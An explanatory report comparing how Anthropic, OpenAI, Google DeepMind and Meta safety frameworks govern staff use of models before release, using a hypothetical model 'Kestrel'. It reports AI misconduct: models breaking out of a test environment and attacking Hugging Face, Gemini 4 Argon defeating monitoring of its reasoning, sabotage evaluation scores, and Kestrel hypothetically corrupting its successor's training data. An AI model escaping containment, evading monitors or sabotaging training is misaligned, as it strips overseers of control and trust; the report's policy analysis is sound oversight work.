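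When the requirement applies, the reviewers see almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. They must not have a financial interest in the company. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the reviewers and to request a review itself. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

METR reviewed part of the February report, with access to material that Anthropic had not published. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. This was a finding about the report's reasoning, and does not mean that the risk was high. The policy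 does not require Anthropic to change its plans when an expert reviewer with inside information rejects the reasoning in a Risk Report.

Employees provide another check. Version 3.0 promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. In July, Anthropic narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees, with a minimally redacted version for the rest, because it considered some information too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The same revision added a requirement that Anthropic disclose every redaction in the public version, at least in general terms.

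### Did Anthropic weaken its commitments?

Critics of the rewrite have focused on the loss of the promise to halt development when safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* compares the new policy unfavourably with that commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on when making decisions. In his view, this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments.

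Anthropic's defence is that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, it would lose the ability to do frontier safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

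The argument is stronger against a promise to pause regardless of what anyone else does than against a commitment to internal controls. A company can log its employees' use of a model, as Anthropic's 2023 policy required, or adopt a Usage Policy for them without stopping AI development. The argument applies more strongly to strict compartmentalisation, which could slow research and reduce the company's lead.

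## What does OpenAI require before its own staff use a model?

Anthropic moved from requiring safeguards to publishing analysis, while OpenAI moved toward requiring safeguards, at least on paper. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put almost no conditions on use by staff. The second, from April 2025, applies to some internal use, and it requires safeguards against the model itself when the model has strong hacking abilities. OpenAI and its critics disagree about when that requirement applies. In late 2026 OpenAI described wider rules for internal use, but in posts on its website rather than in the framework.

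### The beta version: deployment meant release

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. It planned to rate each model from low to critical in each category, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

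In a footnote, OpenAI defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". It defined development as activities that enhance the technology. Staff use of a model for practical work doesn't fit either definition well. Using a model to write code for its successor might count as enhancing the technology, but using it to draft contracts for the legal department would not.

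OpenAI's rules barred it from releasing a model that still rated high for cybersecurity with safeguards in place, but allowed it to continue training the model. Neither the release rule nor the training rule would have stopped its own researchers from using the model. OpenAI also promised to test models before, during and after training, whether or not it planned to release them, so it would at least have known about the danger.

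Two other passages came closer to regulating internal use. If a model rated high without safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen its security, which "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. These limits were meant to prevent theft, but they would also have reduced the number of staff who could use the model. If a model rated critical, OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to, but did not explain what evidence would be dependable enough.

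OpenAI had already considered that a model might manipulate its staff. A sample scorecard included tests of whether a model could persuade employees to run code with a hidden flaw or copy the model's weights. OpenAI listed these tests under persuasion as illustrations and did not base any rule about internal use on them.

### Version 2: some internal agents are covered

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two thresholds, High and Critical, and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that sets out how a model could cause severe harm, what safeguards OpenAI plans, how well they work, and what risk remains.

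OpenAI's examples of what this covers include every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, "including significant agents deployed only internally". As that phrase shows, deployment no longer means only release and now includes internal use. When OpenAI means release alone, it usually writes "external deployment".

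The wider meaning of "deployment" affects when OpenAI must test a model. OpenAI must run automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If Kestrel counts as a significant agent, the tests are due before the thirty researchers start work in May, rather than before the public release in September.

Kestrel might not count, however. OpenAI's example of internal use covers only significant agents that substantially advance the frontier, and OpenAI does not define "significant" or "substantial". A model slightly better than the last one could fall outside this example even if staff use it every day. The general test might still cover such a model, because the list contains only examples. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

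### High applies before deployment, Critical during development

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High capability, and security controls while it is still developing the model. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The difference comes from how OpenAI defines the two thresholds. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, for example by helping more people make known biological weapons, while a Critical model creates a kind of danger with no close precedent. OpenAI can contain much of the risk from a High model by controlling who uses it, but a Critical model could be dangerous while it is still in training.

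Because deployment now includes internal use, the general rule for High models seems to require safeguards before staff use them, but the specific requirements for each category are narrower.

| Category | Requirements at High | Effect on use by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Only through security controls |
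| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Direct, if the use is large-scale |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Only through security controls |

The specific wording presumably takes priority. If so, OpenAI's researchers could use a model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons before anyone had built filters against such requests. OpenAI does say its approach to Critical models must withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders, but for High models it considers insiders mainly as people who might steal something.

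For every category, OpenAI's requirement at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI headed this passage "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", but the text mentions only development. The heading still makes it harder to argue that a finished Critical model is exempt if only staff use it.

The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, although the board can reverse the decision. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

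OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for "major deployments" but doesn't say whether an internal deployment can count as one. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation.

### The safeguards against misalignment

The cybersecurity entry is the only one that imposes safeguards on internal use as such. To meet it, OpenAI must show that a misaligned model could not get around human control and cause severe harm. It has to identify every plausible known way this could happen and answer each with at least one of five claims:

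- The model is not able to carry out the harm autonomously.
- The model applies human values consistently, even in new situations and without instructions.
- The model reliably follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee the model well enough to detect and prevent the harm.
- The model lacks the access it would need, because of how OpenAI has built the surrounding system.

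These claims need very different evidence. Limits on access can protect the company even if the model's aims are bad, while a claim about the model's values depends on judging those aims correctly. The framework lets OpenAI choose which of these claims to make and calls its example safeguards illustrative, so it does not require any particular safeguard.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the day version 2 came out, is the most detailed early criticism of this part. He welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, which he thought much better than the beta version's single sentence. But he objected that OpenAI does not say how certain it must be. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could describe any threshold.

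He also doubted that behavioural tests could rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. A scheming model might take harmful actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. He was more hopeful about oversight and restricted access, provided OpenAI assessed them well.

OpenAI partly anticipates the problem of deception. It lists "undermining safeguards" and "sandbagging", which means performing differently in tests than in real conditions, among capabilities that need more research. If it finds that a model with High or Critical capabilities tends to undermine safeguards, it must account for that in its argument for the safeguards. But this depends on testers discovering the tendency, and Stein-Perlman was concerned that they might not.

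Stein-Perlman's other main criticism was that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers the misalignment safeguards. The table of requirements supports this. OpenAI says it singles out cybersecurity because a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But a model can also do damage with access it already has. Kestrel could have corrupted its successor's training data in June without hacking anything, because engineers had given it the job of preparing that data. Stein-Perlman tentatively wanted the AI self-improvement threshold to trigger the same safeguards.

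In a footnote, he pointed to a possible second trigger based on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI lists among the capabilities that need more research. A model has this capability if it can carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause one of the harms at the High level. OpenAI's "potential response" is to require a misalignment Safeguards Report for any model that has it and is also High or Critical in any category. An autonomous model with dangerous biological knowledge would then need a report too. OpenAI says it will decide later how autonomy should affect the rules for internal deployment.

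### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI could not rule out that possibility because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, so it took a precautionary approach, "activating the associated safeguards".

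*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the High rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. The dispute mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 had made safety frameworks like OpenAI's binding in January. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

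OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the clause was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model needed these safeguards. It had meant that they were necessary only when the cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

Both sides rely on the same row of the framework's table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy. The phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column to the left, where OpenAI describes the risk that a model might bypass its controls.

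OpenAI's reading fits the clause's purpose. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk described beside it. The risk here is that a model defeats the company's controls and goes on to cause harm. A model that cannot act independently for long is unlikely to do that, so it would be reasonable for the safeguards to depend on a model's autonomy.

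The Midas Project's reading fits the document as a whole better. OpenAI defines the trigger for each safeguard in the threshold column, and the cybersecurity threshold does not mention long-range autonomy either. The list of five claims is stronger evidence, because one acceptable way to meet the misalignment standard is to show that a model lacks autonomy. If the clause applied only to models that have it, OpenAI could never use that claim. The claim would not be useful under the framework's other trigger for a misalignment report at High, which also requires long-range autonomy.

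Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. But in April 2025 Stein-Perlman had written in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear". His footnote supports OpenAI's claim that a reasonable reader could be unsure. It also means that the ambiguity had been publicly noted ten months before OpenAI resolved it in its own favour, in a report on a model it was about to release.

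### Did the model lack autonomy?

On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to write a Safeguards Report showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, or make one of the other claims, to keep using the model internally on a large scale. On OpenAI's reading, it owed no such report unless it concluded that the model was autonomous.

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Nolan reports that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the conclusion that the model lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks independently.

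Other results in the system card are mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the attack scenarios that the security company Irregular set to test planning over many stages. In some of Irregular's other tests, it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

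This evidence does not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But OpenAI assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, yet assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have prepared the misalignment safeguards, even on its own reading of the clause.

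The system card also includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When instructed to sabotage another model in short exercises, GPT-5.3-Codex scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. It did not test whether the model could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring, and found that the model seldom acted deceptively.

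OpenAI had monitored employees' use of its Codex models through standard tools for about five months. But the monitoring happened after the fact, so it could not prevent harm, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project was right about the clause, OpenAI would have needed to rely on another claim, such as lack of autonomy, for which it had little evidence.

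The argument about autonomy became much harder to make five months later, in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that the models apparently operated independently for days. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so both conditions it had set out in February now seemed to be met. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked, "where are the safeguards now".

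The attack is good evidence of what the models could do, but it happened during an evaluation, and the clause covers large-scale internal deployment. To show that OpenAI broke the clause, a critic would also need to know how widely staff were using the models at the time and what safeguards applied. OpenAI told Nolan it would publish a technical report when its review was complete.

### Safety cases for training runs

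In February, OpenAI promised that future versions of the framework would make its intended meaning explicit and that internal deployment would be a main focus of those updates. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a broader revision of its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems.

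OpenAI next addressed training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on September 28. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, like those that engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that a safety case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous.

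Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They would apply while Kestrel was still in training, before its thirty researchers started work in May. A developer that had to gather evidence about Kestrel's behaviour at that stage would know more when deciding whether to let staff use it. But a safety case for training does not cover the questions that arise once the company uses Kestrel internally, so the developer would need a separate argument for that use.

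Outside organisations will examine some of the evidence. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert safeguards while staff were using them, and whether anyone would have noticed. It plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors, but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

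### The statement of November 18

Two days later, OpenAI published its statement on the three stages of developing and deploying a model, with a safety review between stages and different main protections at each. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by large numbers of people.

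OpenAI relies less on isolation during internal deployment because staff need models that can carry out tasks, according to a summary of the company's explanation by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Employees can give a model access to more of the internet, internal messages, code and company infrastructure. This increases the risk, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, safeguards in the surrounding systems, and real-time monitoring. It particularly wants to prevent models from evading security restrictions or sending sensitive information to unauthorised places.

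Real-time monitoring would be a substantial improvement on what OpenAI had in February, when it checked internal use only afterwards. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. Its value depends on how well the monitoring helps people notice problems.

The statement also avoids the main uncertainty in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A review at the start of internal deployment does not depend on whether the model is High in cybersecurity, has long-range autonomy, or is in "large-scale" use. Kestrel would need a review before the thirty researchers began using it, even if it had reached no threshold.

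### Which of these standards are in a framework?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be current. In early November, the latest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included no replacement, six weeks after the company wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework counts severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models as a systemic risk, and that wording is broad enough to include use by staff.

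The framework therefore contains the clause on large-scale internal deployment, still in the wording that OpenAI called ambiguous, and the rule that OpenAI must test significant internal agents before deploying them. The narrower reading of the clause comes from a system card. OpenAI describes the safety documentation for training runs, the review before internal deployment and the real-time monitoring in posts on its website.

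Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, employees can report possible violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate, and changes to the framework go through the Safety Advisory Group before leadership decides. Neither procedure clearly applies to what OpenAI says in a post. If OpenAI gave thirty researchers access to Kestrel without the review, it would contradict its public statement, but it would breach the framework only if Kestrel was a "significant" agent that OpenAI had failed to test, or if one of the High or Critical requirements applied.

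## Which internal uses does Google DeepMind's framework cover?

OpenAI describes its review before internal deployment in a post on its website. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, includes a similar review in its framework, but for fewer models and uses. If a model shows certain abilities in AI research or in evading oversight, Google must approve the remaining risk before staff use the model for work that could lead to severe harm. Google does not require this approval for staff to use a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network.

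Google calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of the framework. The table shows how each version addresses internal use, apart from weight security.

| Version | Date | Safeguards for internal use |
|---|---|---|
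| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | Monitoring and restricted use, as illustrations not tied to any CCL |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | No review; automated monitoring for signs of deception in high-stakes deployments |
| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | An approved safety case before large-scale internal deployment, for research-automation CCLs only |
| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Approval of the remaining risk before high-risk internal deployment, for research-automation CCLs and a new, lower threshold for stealth |

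### Versions 1.0 and 2.0: internal monitoring appears, then drops out

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* described four levels of deployment safeguards. At the second-highest level, it suggested automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments to guard against staff using a dangerous capability inappropriately. At the highest, it suggested "highly restricted and monitored internal use".

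The framework did not bind Google to any of these measures. Google called them illustrative and had not yet decided which level of safeguards to apply to each CCL. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the document contained no commitments.

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced a procedure for models that reached a CCL. Google would develop safeguards, write a safety case, and have a corporate governance body approve it. But Google needed this approval only before "general availability deployment", which it defined as a public release without significant restrictions on users. The rule did not cover use by staff or a limited release to selected customers.

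Google based this procedure on the second-highest level of version 1.0 but left out that level's monitoring of internal deployments. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described the new process as more rigorous, which was true for public releases. If Google had built Kestrel and found in April that it had reached a CCL, the company would have needed an approved safety case by September, but not for the research Kestrel did in May and June.

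### Version 3.0: a safety case before large-scale internal use

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the review to some internal use. It allowed external deployments and "large scale internal deployments" only after the "appropriate governance function" had found the safety case adequate for each critical capability level (CCL) the model had reached.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) gave Google's reasons in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model that can greatly accelerate AI research might act without direction, and companies will probably build such models into their AI development and deployment. Such a model could therefore do harm without reaching a customer.

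To prepare the safety case, Google first chooses safeguards, such as monitoring, audits, alignment training and limits on what the model can access. It then tests how well they would hold up in internal and external use, including against the model itself. The reviewers should approve the case if the evidence suggests the safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

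The phrase "each CCL" in the clause covers only the two CCLs in the section on machine learning research and development (ML R&D). One is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other is for a model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI. The equivalent clause in the section on misuse, which deals with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, covers only external deployments.

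If a model had reached both an ML R&D level and the cyberattack level, the clause, read literally, would require an adequate safety case for each level before large-scale internal use. But the section on misuse suggests that Google meant to require only the one for ML R&D.

Google did not define "large scale". Kestrel's thirty researchers in May would probably not have counted as large scale, while access for every engineer in June probably would have. But thirty people can run thousands of copies of a model, and Google did not say whether it measured scale by users, copies or computing power.

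Google also did not say who would decide. Version 2.0 had named three bodies that might approve Google's plans when a model came near a CCL, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, but version 3.0 removed the names. Version 3.1 has a one-paragraph section on governance that identifies no committee or official. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and noted that Google still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, name their chief executives as decision-makers.

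### A threshold that a model reaches by being used

The definition of the lower ML R&D level makes it hard to review a model in advance. A model reaches that level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. In version 2.0, Google wrote "can or has been used", which would have included a model that could accelerate research even if no one had used it that way yet.

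Under the newer wording, Google's staff might have to use Kestrel widely for months before the company could conclude that the model had reached the level. By then, large-scale deployment would already be under way, although the review should come before it. The higher level avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level (CCL). When a model reaches one, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. For ML R&D, it can use evidence about how fast its own research is going. The alert threshold could lead to earlier safeguards, but Google has to approve a safety case only for a model that has reached the CCL itself.

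Google also promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but not before its first internal one. It says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", which lets Google decide when to run earlier tests.

### Version 3.1: risky uses instead of large ones

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the term "large scale" with "high-risk" in describing internal deployments. The glossary defines high-risk internal deployments as releases restricted to Google employees for uses that could "enable severe threat scenarios", and gives two examples: building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D. Google did not mention the change in its list of updates.

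The test now depends on what staff do with a model instead of how many of them use it. The thirty researchers' use of Kestrel in May could be high-risk if they let it design and run experiments, but its use by thousands of employees only to draft emails probably would not be. This test fits the danger of sabotage better, because that danger depends more on what a model can alter than on how many people have access to it.

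It also requires someone to classify each use, and Google does not explain how. A team might start by asking Kestrel to correct code and, weeks later, let it run whole experiments overnight. Unless someone reclassified the work, the work could become high-risk without a review.

Google also tightened the conditions for accepting a risk. In version 3.0 it introduced them with "for example", so it could have accepted a risk on other grounds. It removed those words in version 3.1, so internal deployment at an ML R&D level now has to meet the stated conditions if the use is high-risk.

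### Models that could evade oversight

In version 2.0, Google gave misalignment its own section and set two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out how to reach a goal. At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. At Level 2, Google cannot rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

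For Level 1, Google proposed an automated monitor to check the model's reasoning in high-stakes deployments, and called this an effective safeguard. It also said developers should make a safety case that would hold even if the model were trying to undermine human control, and test the monitoring against that possibility. Google proposed no safeguard for Level 2, where it said research was continuing.

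In version 3.0, Google required a review of internal use for the first time but weakened its wording on the models most likely to deceive a reviewer. It now called monitoring "one possible mitigation" that "may be applied" in high-stakes internal deployments, and described the whole approach as "illustrative only". It also dropped the passage about safety cases for deceptive models.

Version 3.1 reversed much of this. Google merged misalignment and ML R&D into a single area of risk and introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of them, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, repeats the Level 1 definition almost word for word. When a model reaches it, Google "will" periodically assess misalignment risk, taking high-risk internal deployments into account. Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the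 model's reasoning, if the risk from internal use is unacceptable without them.

The framework also requires approval before high-risk internal deployment at this threshold, but it requires a safety case only at a CCL. This threshold is the framework's most important trigger for internal use because Google expects a model to reach it before the ML R&D levels.

Google can still approve such a model without extra safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google bases that judgement partly on observing the model's behaviour, and a model with strong situational awareness may be able to tell when it is being tested. Version 3.1 also has no counterpart to Level 2, so Google no longer sets a threshold for when monitoring stops working.

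### Misuse by employees

In version 3.1, Google made explicit that the framework's misuse rules do not cover internal deployment. Even when a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) for weapons or cyberattacks, Google must show that its deployment safeguards are adequate before deploying the model externally, but not before deploying it internally.

Google says that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal effectively with the risk of insider misuse, and that it will keep monitoring for future risks of this kind. This is a clearer justification than Anthropic has given for leaving weapons risks out of its test for internal models, but the framework gives no evidence that the controls work.

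The framework defines internal deployments as releases to Google employees and external deployments as releases to entities outside Google. Contractors who work on Google's systems do not fit neatly into either group. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse, in which contractors used its models without biological-weapons filters, suggests that the framework should have a clear rule for them.

### What Google has reported about its Gemini models

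Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, had not reached any CCL. But it released the model before publishing the safety report, and critics said this broke the company's public commitments (Fortune, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's document. Even if the model had reached the CCL, the framework would not have required further safeguards against misuse by staff.

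Gemini 4 Argon is a more demanding test of the framework. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's engineers were by then using it for daily tasks such as debugging, moving large codebases and designing algorithms. In an early demonstration, a team of Argon agents found and applied memory savings across Google's data centres.

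Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the TCL for stealth.

Only the stealth TCL directly affects internal use. The ML R&D levels apparently did not apply, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of that research, with people still involved.

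Google's duties begin when a model reaches the TCL, so a model "approaching" the threshold does not trigger them. The company nevertheless assessed the risk of losing control of its models and built a platform for monitoring agents. thezvi reports that it monitors both the models' reasoning and their actions, and that a dedicated team responds to alerts. He also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. Level 2, which Google has since removed, described this kind of problem.

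Google also planned to give its internal teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. This is consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. But if those teams use Argon to build Google's security infrastructure, their work matches one of the framework's two examples of high-risk internal deployment. If Argon had reached the stealth TCL, Google would have needed to approve the misalignment risk before that work began.

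### Approval before use and publication after it

The framework does not require Google to publish such an approval. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. Google states no similar aim to inform the public about internal deployments.

Unlike Google's review, the Risk Report in which Anthropic explains its decision can come after staff have started using a model. A review like Google's could keep Kestrel away from its successor's training data in June, whereas a report in August could only reveal what had already happened. But outsiders can examine the report, while they cannot tell whether a private review took place or how demanding it was.

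With Argon, Google disclosed more than its framework required, including new assessments of research automation and loss of control, and said that rapid progress called for greater transparency. thezvi welcomed the 217-page report but often could not tell what its scores meant. He warned that such broad assessments work only in a company with a strong safety culture, because they leave so much to the judgement of the people in charge.

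## What do the frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers say about internal use?

Google considers what staff will do with a model before deciding whether they may use it. The first framework from Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, had a simpler rule that let fewer employees use more dangerous models. Meta dropped that rule in April 2026, but it now counts use by its own staff as deployment. xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted a one-sentence rule on internal use in December 2025 and removed it six months later. Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a company that builds coding models, treat automated AI research as a danger, and that research happens mostly inside the developer.

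### Meta's first framework: access for a few

Meta (2025), in its *Frontier AI Framework*, sorted models into three risk levels. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" an attack that could lead to catastrophe and if Meta could not reduce that risk. It was High if it gave significant help towards such an attack without making one possible. Meta would give only "a small number of experts" access to a Critical model and only "a core research team" access to a High one.

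Meta intended these limits to prevent theft and listed them beside its protections against hacking, but they would also have restricted ordinary use. If Meta had built Kestrel and rated it High in April, the thirty researchers who started using it in May might have counted as a core research team. Giving every engineer access in June would have violated the limits, unless Meta had first reduced the risk to Moderate.

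An outsider with access to the company's records could have checked such a rule fairly easily, since it mainly involves counting people. But Meta did not say how many experts counted as a small number, who would choose them or what they could do with the model. Capping the number of people who use the model also does not limit how much work it does.

Meta defined "release" unusually broadly, as any way of giving access to a model. This included a "closed deployment", in which a model is "deployed internally or in Meta products", so an engineer's research assistant fell into the same category as a chatbot in WhatsApp. Meta's instruction for models at the High level was "Do not release", which probably meant no external release, since Meta promised in another passage not to release a High model "externally". Read literally, the instruction would have banned all use by staff, but Meta cannot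 have intended that because the same row of its table gave a core research team access.

Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said that automated AI research might enhance a model's other capabilities, and that it would take this into account in testing. A model that could automate research but could not help an attacker would not have triggered any safeguard.

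### Meta's 2026 framework: internal use counts as deployment

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this document on April 7, 2026. It lists five types of deployment, starting with internal deployment, which it defines as "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel". It also applies to any sufficiently advanced model that Meta is "developing for deployment", so it can cover a model that Meta never plans to release.

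Meta removed the limits that reserved dangerous models for small groups, though its announcement described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". For both High and Critical models, Meta now promises "heightened access controls to model weights", which would not stop thousands of engineers from using a model through an internal tool. The change log lists the change in the measure for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but not the removal of the access limits.

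Meta gives a possible reason elsewhere in the document, where it says that strictly limiting access to a Critical model's weights would be incompatible with active development, "which requires broader team interaction with the model". A few experts would struggle to finish a model that normally needs a large team.

The new rule for High models could protect against more than the old limits did. Meta will deploy such a model "only if sufficient mitigations are defined, implemented and validated" to reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. Because deployment includes internal deployment, this seems to require working safeguards before any employee uses the model. However, Meta adds that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment. It does not list which ones apply to internal use, so readers have to infer them for each risk.

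For chemical and biological weapons, Meta promises only not to deploy a High model "externally" without strong evidence that its safeguards work, so staff could apparently use the model before then. But Meta can rate a model Critical if it could contribute to an attack before full deployment, including through "internal usage", and will then develop it further only with validated safeguards. Google, by contrast, relies on its baseline controls to prevent employees from misusing such a model.

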